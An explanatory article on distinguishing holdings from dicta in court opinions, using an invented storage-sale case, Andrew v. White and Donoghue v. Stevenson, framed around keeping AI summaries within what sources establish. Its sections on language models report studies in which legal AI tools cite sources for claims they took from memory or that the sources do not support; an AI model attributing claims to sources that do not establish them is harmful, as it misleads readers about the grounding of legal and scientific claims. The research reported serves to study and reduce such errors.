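# Holdings, dicta and AI summaries: keeping claims within what sources establish

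## Court opinions, precedent and AI summaries: the basic terms

In common-law countries, such as England, the United States and most of the Commonwealth, judges make part of the law by deciding cases. When a senior court settles a point of law, lower courts must follow it, but they don't have to follow everything else the senior judges wrote in their opinion. Lawyers call the binding part the holding and the rest dicta (singular: dictum). Many people now rely on AI systems to summarise court opinions, scientific papers and official reports instead of reading them. These summaries can fail to preserve the difference between what a document establishes and what it merely contains.

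In an invented case, Ms Dunn rents a unit from Larkfield Storage and misses a payment. A statute lets the company sell a customer's goods once it has given "notice". Ms Dunn has told Larkfield that she closed her old email address, but the company emails its notice there and then sells her furniture. She sues and wins. The court rules that a company does not give notice by writing to an address it knows is closed. The judge adds that a text message to her phone would probably have been enough. He later says that he would set aside the sale in a different, hypothetical dispute, in which Larkfield gives proper notice but sells the goods to its own manager.

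An AI tool condenses the opinion into one sentence: "The court held that notice sent to an email address known to be closed is invalid, that notice by text message is valid, and that a storage company may not sell a customer's goods to its own staff." Each item has some basis in the opinion, but only the first is a holding. Nobody had sent Ms Dunn a text message, and nobody at Larkfield had bought her furniture, so the court did not have to decide either of the other two points. A storage company that switched to text messages because of this summary could lose its next case, because the next judge would be free to disagree with the court's remark about them.

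### What an opinion contains

A judicial opinion (English lawyers usually say "judgment") is the document in which judges explain their decision. It normally sets out the facts of the case. SMU's *Case Briefing*, a guide for law students, describes these as the record of the dispute that the lower courts established. The opinion also identifies the issue, the legal question the court has to answer. In Ms Dunn's case, the issue is whether an email to a dead address counts as notice.

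Most of an opinion is reasoning, in which the court applies general rules from statutes or earlier cases to the particular facts. Most dicta also appear there, since judges restate the lawyers' arguments before answering them, compare the dispute with others, and test a proposed rule on hypothetical facts. The disposition is the order that ends the matter. On appeal it may be a single line in which the court affirms the decision below, reverses it or sends the case back, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *How to Brief a Case* explains.

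Judges who hear a case together may write separate opinions. A majority opinion gives the view of most of them. A judge who agrees with the result but wants to add to the reasons or change them writes a concurrence, and one who disagrees with the result writes a dissent, which binds nobody. These opinions can all appear in one file under one case name, so a reader who takes a sentence from the dissent may state the opposite of the law. Language models have some trouble telling majority opinions from dissents. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York appellate decisions and asked them to check claims against it. On average, the models correctly rejected 96% of the claims that simply reversed the outcome, but only 86% of those that credited the majority's holding to a dissent or a dissent's view to the majority.

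### Precedent, and who must follow whom

Precedent is the practice of treating earlier decisions as law for later cases. Lord Neuberger, in the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016), called it fundamental to any system in which judges develop the law, and warned that without it the law "becomes anarchic". His judgment sets out the hierarchy for England and Wales. On points of law, the Supreme Court's decisions bind the Court of Appeal, the decisions of both bind the High Court, and the decisions of all three bind circuit judges.

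A court's duty to follow decisions made at its own level is looser. The Court of Appeal must follow its own earlier decisions, with a few exceptions. High Court judges generally follow one another's decisions but have no strict duty to. The country's highest court has been free since 1966 to depart from its own past decisions, though it rarely does.

American lawyers distinguish vertical precedent, which comes from a higher court, from horizontal precedent, which comes from the same court's earlier decisions. A federal appeals court's decisions bind trial courts only in its own circuit, or region, while each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law. Whether an opinion is binding therefore depends on both the court that issued it and the court deciding the later case. A judge in one city may have to follow an opinion that a judge in another may consider but need not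 follow.

Persuasive authority is authority that a judge may follow but does not have to. Decisions of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council are an example. It hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories, and its judges are mostly the same as those of the UK Supreme Court. But it is not a UK court, so its decisions carry great weight in England without binding judges there. In *Willers*, the trial judge faced a binding House of Lords decision and a later Privy Council decision that conflicted with it. The UK Supreme Court ruled that an English judge in that position must follow the binding decision, unless the Privy Council has expressly directed that its own decision represents the law of England and Wales.

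Dicta are persuasive authority too. English lawyers call the holding the *ratio decidendi* (the reason for the decision) and dicta *obiter dicta* (things said by the way). In the Court of Appeal case *R (Youngsam) v Parole Board* (2019), Lord Justice Leggatt described the ratio as a general proposition, derived from a past case, that has the force of law in later ones. He wrote that the careful remarks of eminent judges may be strongly persuasive, but that only the ratio binds, and that even the Supreme Court cannot overrule a binding decision in a dictum. Tyler, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, says that in most jurisdictions a court's statement of law is a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome of the case. Lawyers dispute the exact definition, but this one is enough for an introduction.

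The study site Maths Genie illustrates dicta with two English criminal cases. In *R v Howe* (1987), defendants charged with murder argued that they had acted under threats. The House of Lords held that such duress is no defence to murder, and its judges added that it should be no defence to attempted murder either. That remark was a dictum because nobody in *Howe* was charged with attempted murder. When a defendant who did face that charge reached the same court in *R v Gotts* (1992), the judges were free to reject the remark. They adopted it, and it became a holding only then. A 1988 summary of *Howe* that presented both rules as holdings would have matched the eventual law but misstated what the case decided.

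A published law report opens with a headnote, a short summary of the decision that labels the ratio and any dicta differently. According to *Ratio decidendi*, a glossary entry from the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), the headnote should state the ratio accurately, usually in paragraphs that begin with the word "Held". Any dictum the reporter includes comes afterwards, marked *per curiam* if the remark is the court's or *per* and a name if it is one judge's, according to ICLR's *Obiter dicta*.

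### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. When a user supplies an opinion and asks for a summary, the model works from the opinion, the request and whatever it has written so far. It also draws on what it retained from training, which researchers call its parametric memory. A sentence in the summary may come from the opinion, from memory or from both, and it looks the same to the reader in each case. The model labels sentences with terms such as "Held" or "per curiam" only if it has learned to do so.

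Without a document to work from, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes RAG as having two steps and compares it to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. First, a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the user's question, either by matching keywords or by converting texts into lists of numbers and looking for those that are close together. The software then gives the model these documents along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

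RAG helps prevent tools from inventing sources. The original system searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), so it could not invent the address of a source. A tool that takes its links from a database of real cases has the same advantage. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) separates fabrication, where the cited authority does not exist, from misrepresentation, where it exists but does not support the point. Looking up the case in a database exposes most fabrications. One court filing that Verma reproduces does not fit neatly into either category, because it correctly cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attaches a quotation that appears nowhere in the opinion. A word search would expose the quotation, much as a database lookup exposes an invented case, so it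 makes sense to count invented quotations as fabrication too and to reserve "misrepresentation" for citing a real source for a claim it does not support.

Linking to a real document does little to prevent this second kind of error. Magesh and colleagues imagine a tool that links every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and so never cites a case that does not exist. When they asked a real product, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a genuine 2010 decision by another judge. They suspect that the search step matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name. An answer can also be true when its citation does not support it. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded", as when a tool correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda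 v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a system may retrieve relevant passages and still draw conclusions that they do not support. One reason is that the model may not have used the passages. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a fact, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the replacement had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory.

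In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried citations, about the same share as for claims taken from the text, even though every passage that had contained the date now gave a different one. The rates depend on the test (they rose when the false date was further from the true one) and should not be assumed to hold for today's leading systems. But the experiment shows that a model can cite a source for a claim it did not take from that source.

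Background knowledge can also lead a model to make errors when its only task is to check a claim against the full opinion. In Demir and Canbaz's test, one claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion identified the traffic law the defendant had broken only by number. Most of the models marked the claim as supported, presumably because they drew on background knowledge of what that law covers. Overall, the seven models marked 15.4% of the claims with no basis in the opinion as supported, with rates ranging from 3.7% for the best model to 48.8% for the worst. Treating the traffic example as an error is strict, since a lawyer might well accept the description. But a citation tells readers where to find the support for a claim, and the cited opinion doesn't contain those words.

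### Evidential scope, and two ways of exceeding it

The evidential scope of a source is the set of claims it establishes and the conditions under which it establishes them. The opinion in Ms Dunn's case establishes only that, under this statute, a storage company does not give notice by emailing an address it knows the customer has closed. The text message and the sale to the manager are outside its scope, although both appear in the opinion.

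The idea applies to research as well. Suppose researchers give a new drug to adults between 40 and 60 with mildly raised blood pressure, and after twelve weeks their pressure has fallen further than that of a similar group taking a dummy pill. The researchers end the paper by suggesting that the drug might also prevent strokes, which they did not measure. The paper establishes the fall in blood pressure in people like these over twelve weeks, but nothing about strokes.

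A status error presents as established something that the source only mentions, assumes, quotes or guesses. For example, "The trial found that the drug prevents strokes" is a status error if the trial only suggested that it does. Magesh and colleagues found a legal example in an answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online world Second Life. According to the tool, the court had recognised participants' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they made. Those words were in the opinion, but the court was using them to describe what the defendant, the company behind Second Life, had announced it would do.

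A breadth error states a real ruling or finding more widely than the source supports. "The court held that storage companies cannot give notice by email" is a breadth error about Ms Dunn's case, because the ruling covered only one dead address and a company that knew about it. A scientific example is telling an 80-year-old with severe hypertension, without qualification, that "the drug lowers blood pressure". Breadth is harder to judge than status because some widening is legitimate. A holding that applied only to Ms Dunn's furniture would be of little use, and Lewis & Clark Law School tells its students to state a holding broadly enough to be useful in later cases and narrowly enough to fit the case that produced it.

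Both errors misrepresent the source, and they are harder to spot than a citation to the wrong case because a reader who follows the link finds a passage on the right subject, often in nearly the same words. A writer can correct a status error by changing the verb or the speaker ("the judge suggested", "the company announced"), and a breadth error by restoring the missing conditions. One sentence can contain both errors. For example, a summary might turn the judge's remark about Ms Dunn's phone into a holding that text messages are always valid notice.

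Lawyers have had to guard against both errors for as long as courts have followed precedent, because the opposing side has every reason to point them out. The law's way of limiting what a case stands for might also help keep AI summaries within their sources, but there are two difficulties. First, a court with the authority to decide a point makes law by deciding it, whereas researchers do not make a drug work by saying that it does. Second, the method has to be clear enough for a person or an AI system to apply, and judges themselves disagree about where a holding ends.

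## How courts tell a holding from a dictum

American judges usually trace the rule about dicta to *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), in which two brothers convicted in Norfolk of selling lottery tickets appealed to the Supreme Court. Virginia's lawyers argued that the Court had no power to hear the appeal, and they quoted broad remarks about its jurisdiction from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). Chief Justice John Marshall, who had written those remarks, answered that general expressions in an opinion should be read in connection with the case in which they were used. If they "go beyond the case", later courts may respect them but should not treat them as controlling.

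Marshall's reason was that "the question actually before the court is investigated with care", whereas judges consider other principles only as they relate to that question and seldom work out what they would mean in other cases. In Ms Dunn's case, the lawyers on both sides had good reason to argue about the closed email address. Nobody argued about text messages, so the judge wasn't told how often customers change their phone numbers.

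Dorf (1994), in *Dicta and Article III*, classes this as an argument from accuracy, in which dicta are more likely to be wrong because judges think less carefully about them. American courts sometimes rely instead on an argument from legitimacy, which is that a court has authority only to settle the dispute in front of it, and a judge who lays down rules for other disputes is doing the legislature's job. Both arguments rest on disputed assumptions. A lawyer trained in continental Europe might doubt that two opposing advocates bring out the truth better than a judge who investigates independently. Some American scholars think modern litigation requires courts to frame and answer broad questions. Dorf still accepts both arguments as starting points, because American legal practice is built around them.

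The two arguments can support different answers. Suppose both sides argue a point thoroughly and the judge rules on it with care, but the court could have decided the case without it. Later courts have good reason to follow that ruling if accuracy is what matters, but they should follow only what the dispute required if the concern is legitimacy.

Marshall's maxim provides no method for finding the boundary between holding and dictum. As Dorf points out, the phrase "beyond the case" helps only a reader who already knows how far the case went. Judges seldom mark the boundary either. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005) remark in *Defining Dicta* that appellate decisions do not come with code books, and that even a judge who announces a holding perhaps should not have the final word on how much it covers.

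### Five tests

Ms Dunn's case can serve to compare the tests if it becomes slightly more complicated. Suppose the storage statute also requires companies to sell goods at a "public auction", and Larkfield sold her furniture on a website open only to registered dealers. The judge now gives two reasons for ruling in her favour and says that either would be enough:

- **The dead-address ruling:** a company does not give notice by emailing an address it knows is closed.
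- **The auction ruling:** a sale open only to dealers is not a public auction.

Ms Dunn's lawyer had also argued that an email can never be notice under the statute. The judge rejects this argument and rules that an email to a working address is good notice (the "working-address ruling"). As before, he adds that a text message would probably have been enough.

**Strict necessity.** Under the usual American definition, a holding must be necessary to the outcome. In *The Study of Cases* (second edition, 1894), the Harvard law professor Eugene Wambaugh gave students a test for this. The student carefully writes out a proposition of law from the opinion, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed version. If not, the case is a precedent for the original proposition; otherwise it is not.

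The method works well on the simple version of Ms Dunn's case, where the dead address was the only thing wrong with the sale. If emailing a closed address counted as notice, she would lose, so the dead-address ruling is a holding. If a text message did not count as notice, she would still win, so that remark is a dictum. But when the judge adds the auction ruling, neither of his reasons qualifies as a holding, because she would still win on one if the other were reversed.

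**Material facts.** Arthur Goodhart, an American-born jurist who worked in England, proposed a different method in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1930. According to *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021), he had noticed that judges decide many cases with little or no reasoning. If such cases are precedents at all, their binding force must come from something other than the judge's argument.

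A reader following Goodhart picks out the facts the judge treated as material and joins them to the decision, forming a rule that "where these facts are present, this result follows". For the dead-address ruling, she keeps the storage company, the closed account and the company's knowledge that it was closed, but not the fact that the goods were furniture. The rule doesn't cover the remark about text messages, because nobody sent one, or the working-address ruling, because Ms Dunn's address did not work.

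Tyler calls one reading of necessity "facts plus outcome" and treats Goodhart as a supporter of it. He illustrates it with a statute that bans vehicles from a park. A court throws out a woman's conviction for riding a tricycle there, reasoning that human-powered objects are not vehicles. Under this reading, a later court must respect the earlier result but not the reason for it, so it may still uphold a cyclist's conviction if it can find a rationale that would also have let the tricycle rider go.

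Ms Dunn's case can therefore be read in two ways. Goodhart relied on the judge's own view of which facts mattered. Since this judge said that either flaw was enough, the case seems to set two separate rules on his approach. But a later judge who looked only at the facts and the outcome could say that the case covers only sales with both flaws.

**The judge's argument.** Valvoda and colleagues attribute the opposite approach to Lord Halsbury, an English Lord Chancellor, and say it is still the conventional view. The reader finds the passage where the judge explains the result, extracts the legal test the judge applied, and treats that test as binding, with the facts secondary. This allows more abstract comparisons. A reader who follows the argument of an earlier case about physical pain may extend it to psychological pain, while one who matches facts would compare the pain of a knife wound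 with that of a wound from another instrument.

Both of the judge's reasons explain why Ms Dunn won, so both are binding. The working-address ruling is harder to classify, because it is part of his discussion of notice but didn't help her. Naming this approach after Halsbury is slightly awkward, since he warned in *Quinn v Leathem* (1901) that the facts of a case limit any general language in the judgment.

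**The decisional path.** Abramowicz and Stearns found all the existing definitions inadequate and wrote their own. In *Defining Dicta*, a holding consists of propositions "along the chosen decisional path or paths of reasoning" that also meet three further conditions. A reader can apply the definition to one proposition at a time:

1. *Is it on the path the court chose?* Several lines of reasoning may lead to the same result. Only the line or lines that the court actually took count, however attractive the others may be.
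2. *Did the court actually decide it?* A point that the judge assumed for the sake of argument, or expressly left open, does not qualify.
3. *Does it rest on the facts of the case?* The remark about text messages fails here, as would any ruling on a hypothetical dispute.
4. *Does it lead to the judgment?* A ruling that favoured the losing side does not, even if the judge reasoned it out at length.

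A proposition that meets all four conditions is part of the holding, and everything else is dicta. The plural "paths" covers cases where a court reaches its result by two routes, so the dead-address and auction rulings are both part of the holding. The working-address ruling fails two of the conditions because it does not rest on the facts and it favoured Larkfield, which lost.

**The adjudicative model.** The state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, use what Tyler calls the adjudicative model. A reader lists the issues in the case and checks which of them the court expressly resolved. Each of those rulings is a holding, whether or not it was necessary to the result. The one exception is that a court without jurisdiction over a case can make binding law only about jurisdiction. Ms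 Dunn's lawyer had put the validity of email in issue, so the working-address ruling binds later courts, as do the two reasons for her victory. The remark about text messages still does not bind them, because it did not resolve anything the parties had disputed.

The tests disagree in the same way about a real case, *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014). The US Supreme Court had to decide whether the president could fill vacant posts without the Senate's approval during a three-day break in its session. The Court ruled that he may make such appointments during breaks within a session, and that he may fill posts that were already vacant when the break began. It then ruled that three days was too short a break. That ruling was enough to defeat the appointments, so the two rulings in the president's favour were unnecessary. A court using the necessity test would therefore call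 them dicta, but they are holdings under the adjudicative model.

Tyler compared how the Ninth Circuit treated its own precedents before and after it adopted the model in the early 2000s. He found that the court became more likely to follow them in cases where the line between holding and dictum was disputed. But he argues that the model also gives judges an incentive to settle issues they could have left alone, which may lower the quality of the rules and gives more influence to judges with unusual views. Ronald Gould, a Ninth Circuit judge, was impatient with the debate at the time, writing in 2001 that it was "interesting and might be beneficial in a law journal", as Abramowicz and Stearns report.

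The tests sort the judge's three rulings in Ms Dunn's case as follows. All five treat the remark about text messages as a dictum.

| Test | Dead-address ruling | Auction ruling | Working-address ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity (Wambaugh) | Dictum | Dictum | Dictum |
| Material facts (Goodhart) | Holding, or binding only where both flaws are present | Holding, or binding only where both flaws are present | Dictum |
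| The judge's argument (Halsbury) | Holding | Holding | Unclear |
| Decisional path | Holding | Holding | Dictum |
| Adjudicative model | Holding | Holding | Holding |

### When a court gives two reasons

Under strict necessity, a judge who gives two sufficient reasons for a result makes less law than a judge who gives one, because each reason makes the other dispensable. A narrower rule, that a sale is unlawful if the company both emailed a dead address and held a dealers-only auction, does pass Wambaugh's test, because Ms Dunn would lose if it were reversed. But that rule doesn't help a later customer whose storage company emails a closed address and then holds a proper public auction.

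Courts that use the necessity test have mostly refused to call a reason for a decision a dictum just because the court gave another reason as well. The US Supreme Court took this position in *Woods v. Interstate Realty Co.* (1949), as did the House of Lords in *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950). A defender of Wambaugh can reach the same result by testing each reason separately. With the auction ruling removed from the opinion, reversing the dead-address ruling makes Ms Dunn lose, so the dead-address ruling passes the test. The auction ruling passes in the same way when the dead-address ruling is removed, but the remark about text messages still fails.

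Dorf proposes a larger change, in which the line between holding and dictum would depend on the court's rationale. The holding would include propositions essential to the reasoning the court gave, not merely those essential to the result. A second reason would cause no special difficulty, because the court rested its decision on both reasons.

The exception seems right, because lawyers on both sides normally argue each ground, the judge relies on each to decide the dispute, and a judge with doubts about one of them can leave it out. There are still reasons for the strict view. A judge who has already found one sufficient reason may be less careful with the next, which is a milder form of Marshall's worry about asides. A judge who wants to make law on a favourite point can also add it as an extra ground. Once courts make the exception, they ask whether the court gave the ruling as a reason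 for the result, rather than whether the result depended on it.

This shift is easy to miss because "necessary" has no settled meaning. Tyler finds four meanings in recent Supreme Court opinions, and what Ms Dunn's case held depends on which one is used. If the holding is the proposition that the outcome follows from the facts, her case covers only sales with both flaws. If it is the main rationale for the outcome, a reader has to guess which reason the judge thought more important. If it is any condition without which the outcome would have changed, neither reason qualifies. If it is any proposition on the court's analytical route to the outcome, both reasons qualify, and the working-address ruling may too.

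### A test on case data

In 2021, Valvoda and colleagues tried to find out whether judges behave more as Halsbury or as Goodhart would expect. They used about 9,600 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings. They trained Longformer, a language model, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find a state had violated.

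One version of the model received only the facts of the new case. Another also received the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases that the judges cited, to represent Goodhart's view. To represent Halsbury's, the researchers gave a third version the arguments and outcomes of those earlier cases. They then measured how uncertain each version remained about the result, in nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The figure was 2.99 nats with the new facts alone, 2.81 with the facts of the precedents added and 2.68 with their arguments added. The precedents' facts therefore removed 0.18 nats, or 6% of the uncertainty, and their arguments removed 0.31 nats, or 10%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, which does not match its results.)

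Valvoda and colleagues concluded that Halsbury's view fits this court better. The pattern varied by article. Arguments were more informative in torture cases, for instance, and facts in right-to-life cases, although the numbers for single articles were too small to be conclusive.

The experiment provides little evidence about what binds a court. The European Court of Human Rights has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, and the model received only the first few hundred words of material from the earlier cases. More fundamentally, a passage can help predict later decisions without binding anyone. For example, a famous dictum will predict decisions very well if judges habitually follow it.

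### One sentence in *Payne v. Tennessee*

The difference between a holding and a dictum determined whether a federal court would consider the claim of Brenda Andrew, a prisoner on Oklahoma's death row. A jury convicted her in 2004 of murdering her husband. Prosecutors had presented evidence about her sexual partners over two decades, the outfits she wore to dinner and the underwear she packed for a trip. The state later conceded that much of this was irrelevant, but Oklahoma's highest criminal court found the error harmless because the other evidence against her was overwhelming.

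Andrew then asked the federal courts for habeas corpus, a remedy for unlawful imprisonment. A 1996 statute, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, restricts this remedy for prisoners whose claims a state court has already rejected. Andrew had to show that the Oklahoma court had unreasonably applied "clearly established" federal law, which includes only the Supreme Court's holdings, not its dicta.

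She relied on *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Earlier decisions had barred prosecutors in death penalty cases from presenting victim impact evidence at sentencing. Such evidence describes the victim and the harm the killing caused. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court lifted the ban but added that defendants could still invoke the Constitution's Due Process Clause if evidence was so prejudicial that it made their trial "fundamentally unfair". The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, called this statement a "pronouncement", not a holding. It therefore rejected Andrew's claim without considering whether the sexual evidence had made her trial unfair.

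In *Andrew v. White* (2025), the Supreme Court set that decision aside in an unsigned majority opinion. The majority defined a holding, for the purposes of the 1996 statute, as a legal rule or principle that the Court relies on to decide a case. It reasoned that the Court in *Payne* was willing to remove one protection for defendants partly because the Due Process Clause still protected them. It therefore considered the principle that due process can protect a defendant against unduly prejudicial evidence "indispensable" to the decision in *Payne*. The majority added that the principle was not new in 1991 and that the Court had relied on it since. Justice Alito agreed that the Court's cases established the principle, but took no view on whether Andrew's trial had been bad enough to violate it.

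Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. He wrote that the victim impact evidence in *Payne* had served legitimate purposes and the defendant lost, so a sentence about a different case, with unfair evidence, was not necessary to that result. He also objected that the trade-off the majority described, one protection for another, appears nowhere in the *Payne* opinion. In his view, the *Payne* Court more plausibly meant only that lifting a blanket ban did not rule out challenges in particular cases, a kind of dictum that is common when courts reject sweeping arguments. He quoted Marshall's maxim from *Cohens* to support a narrow reading.

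Under Wambaugh's method, the question is whether the justices in *Payne* would still have lifted the ban if they had believed that due process gives no protection against unfair evidence. The majority's account implies that they might not have, while Thomas thought it implausible that they would have kept a blanket ban on evidence that is usually legitimate. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because the opinion does not settle what the justices would have done in that case. Goodhart's test favours the dissent, because no unfair evidence was before the Court in *Payne*, while Halsbury's favours the majority if the sentence was part of the Court's argument for lifting the ban rather than a reassurance added to it.

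Thomas also argued that even if the sentence was a holding, a reasonable judge could limit it to victim impact evidence, the only kind at issue in *Payne*. He added that a few months after *Payne*, the Court had declined in *Estelle v. McGuire* to decide whether admitting irrelevant evidence violates due process, which would have been strange if *Payne* had already answered the question. The majority replied that the questions were different, because *Payne* did not make all irrelevant evidence unconstitutional, only evidence prejudicial enough to make a trial fundamentally unfair.

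Like other Supreme Court reports, the official report of *Payne* opens with a syllabus, a summary that the Court's reporter of decisions prepares and that is not part of the opinion. The syllabus differs from the opinion on a point that bears on Thomas's narrower reading: it applies the due process rule when "victim impact evidence" is too prejudicial, while the opinion refers only to "evidence". A lawyer who read only the syllabus would have thought the rule Andrew needed was limited to a kind of evidence that her case did not involve.

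The justices also disagreed about how to treat a precedent whose holding is debatable. The Supreme Court majority said that federal judges must work out for themselves what the Court's holdings are, and defer only to how a state court applied them. Thomas replied that "a debatable holding does not clearly establish anything". His point has some force, because the statute requires *clearly* established law, and the Tenth Circuit and two justices had read *Payne* the other way.

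A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Fourteenth Amendment — Due Process — Habeas Corpus — Andrew v. White* (2025), concludes that the majority stretched the existing law more than it admitted. For example, the majority cited *White v. Woodall* (2014) for the statement that a principle is clearly established if it is a holding. In *Woodall*, the Court had said that clearly established law "includes only" its holdings. Under that wording, a principle had to be a holding to be clearly established, but being a holding was not necessarily enough. The comment accepts that the Court had the authority to adopt the broader rule in 2025, but adopting it then did not make it part of the 2014 opinion.

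The Court did not decide that Andrew's trial had been unfair. It sent that question back to the Tenth Circuit, which ruled against her again in January 2026. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Brenda Andrew* (2026), the full court refused on 14 August to rehear the case, and her lawyer said she would return to the Supreme Court. Richard Federico, the only judge to write in dissent, objected to the panel's reasoning that the irrelevant evidence did not concern the jury's central issues. In his opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Andrew v. Tinsley*, he argued that irrelevant evidence is dangerous precisely because it draws jurors away from those issues.

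Some news coverage went beyond what the Court had decided. *High Court Ruling On Sexist Prosecution Has Broad Impact* (Poggio, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360, correctly describes the ruling as one about clearly established law, but its photo caption says the Supreme Court found that gender bias had prevented Andrew from receiving a fair trial.

By May 2026, judges had cited *Andrew* in well over 100 decisions, most of them refusing relief. Poggio found that the judges disagreed about its reach. Some treated it as a narrow correction tied to the extreme evidence in Andrew's case, and others as general guidance on unfair trials. A federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania relied on it when she recommended relief for a death row prisoner whose trial court had excluded potential jurors because they had relatives in prison, a complaint unrelated to prejudicial evidence.

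## How broadly a holding may be stated

Even after finding a holding, a reader must decide how broadly to state it, a problem the judges who disagreed about the reach of *Andrew v. White* also faced. The ruling could be read as a rule about sexual evidence, prejudicial evidence of any kind, or unfair trials in general. Lawyers call these levels of generality and often teach them with a case about a snail.

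In August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue an ice cream and a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. The ginger beer came in a sealed, opaque glass bottle. Donoghue said she had already drunk some when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposing snail floated into the tumbler. She said it made her ill. Because her friend had paid, Donoghue had no contract with the café to sue on, so she claimed £500 from David Stevenson, who had made the ginger beer.

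The preliminary question before the House of Lords was whether the law gave Donoghue a claim if everything she alleged was true. The judges ruled by three to two that it did. They did not find that the snail existed, and no court ever did, because Stevenson died before the trial and the parties settled. According to *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (2014), a speech published by the Supreme Court of Western Australia, an English appeal judge said in 1942 that Stevenson's own barrister had told him there was no snail. A summary saying that the Lords "found" a snail in the bottle therefore contains a status error, even if it words the rule carefully.

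### Six statements of one ruling

The following statements run from narrowest to most general. The judges' words come from the report of *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) in the Scottish Law Reports.

1. *Stevenson owed Mrs Donoghue a duty to take reasonable care that no snail got into her ginger beer.* The alleged facts support every word, but the statement settles no dispute except hers.
2. *A maker of ginger beer in sealed, opaque bottles owes the people who drink it a duty to take care to keep snails out.* The facts support this and somewhat more, because nobody thought the kind of animal mattered. Scottish judges had recently rejected two claims about mice in ginger beer. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, could see no difference between those claims and this one except that "a mouse is not a snail".
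3. *A manufacturer of food or drink owes the consumer a duty of care if nobody can inspect the product before it reaches the consumer.* Sealed ginger beer is a typical example, and a sealed box of chocolates resembles it in every way the majority relied on. The facts provide no support for a duty over loose apples, which a shopkeeper can examine.
4. *A manufacturer of any product owes that duty if he intends it to reach the consumer as it left him, with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way, and knows that carelessness will injure the consumer's life or property.* Lord Atkin, in the majority, ended his judgment with a proposition very close to this. The facts support the part about inspection. They do not include soap or ointment, which he discussed only as further examples, or damage to property, since Mrs Donoghue complained only of illness.
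5. *Anyone who makes or repairs an article owes a duty of care to everyone who lawfully uses it.* The case involved no repairer, and no article that a buyer could have examined. This version comes from the two dissenters, who argued that Mrs Donoghue could win only if the law went this far. Lord Buckmaster thought it would then have to cover badly built houses as well, and asked, "If one step, why not fifty?"
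6. *Everyone must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that could foreseeably injure their neighbours, meaning people so closely and directly affected that one ought to have them in mind.* This is Lord Atkin's "neighbour principle", the most famous passage in the case. Mrs Donoghue fits it, but so do a driver's passengers and a surgeon's patients, and nobody in the case had argued about them.

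The sixth statement covers conduct of every kind, while the fifth covers only articles. But the sixth is not wider in every respect, because it protects only people who are closely affected, and the fifth protects every lawful user.

Even the official materials differ on how broad the holding is. The headnote in the Scottish report limits the ruling to products "intended for human consumption", as in the third statement, whereas Lord Atkin's closing proposition refers simply to products. He also warned of "the danger of stating propositions of law in wider terms than is necessary" in the same judgment in which he set out the neighbour principle.

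The number of ways to state a holding multiplies with the ways to describe each fact. The legal scholar Julius Stone described one fact, the thing that caused the harm, in seven ways, from "an opaque bottle of ginger beer" to any thing at all, including land and buildings (Michaels, 2017, *The Holding-Dictum Spectrum*). If the defendant can also be described in four ways (a ginger beer maker, a manufacturer, a supplier, anyone), the same case yields 28 candidate rules. A reader who follows Goodhart's instruction to keep the material facts must still decide how to describe each of them.

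### How later courts fix the level

Later judges choose among these statements when a new dispute requires it. A judge *distinguishes* an earlier case by pointing to a factual difference that makes the earlier rule inapplicable. A judge *extends* a case by applying its reasoning to facts that its rule did not cover. *Narrowing* is more awkward, because the judge reads the earlier rule as not covering the new facts even though, on its most natural reading, it does.

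The judges in *Donoghue* disagreed about how broadly to state older cases. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a man thrown from a defective mail coach had sued the contractor responsible for keeping it in repair, and lost. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, took the case to mean that the manufacturer of any article is not liable to a stranger injured by its faulty construction, since nothing about coaches put them in a special category. Lord Atkin replied that the injured man had relied only on a duty arising from the repair contract. On that reading, the court had decided nothing about duties that exist without a contract, so Lord Atkin could distinguish the case. Lord Tomlin, who also dissented, objected that the man's written claim had expressly alleged negligence.

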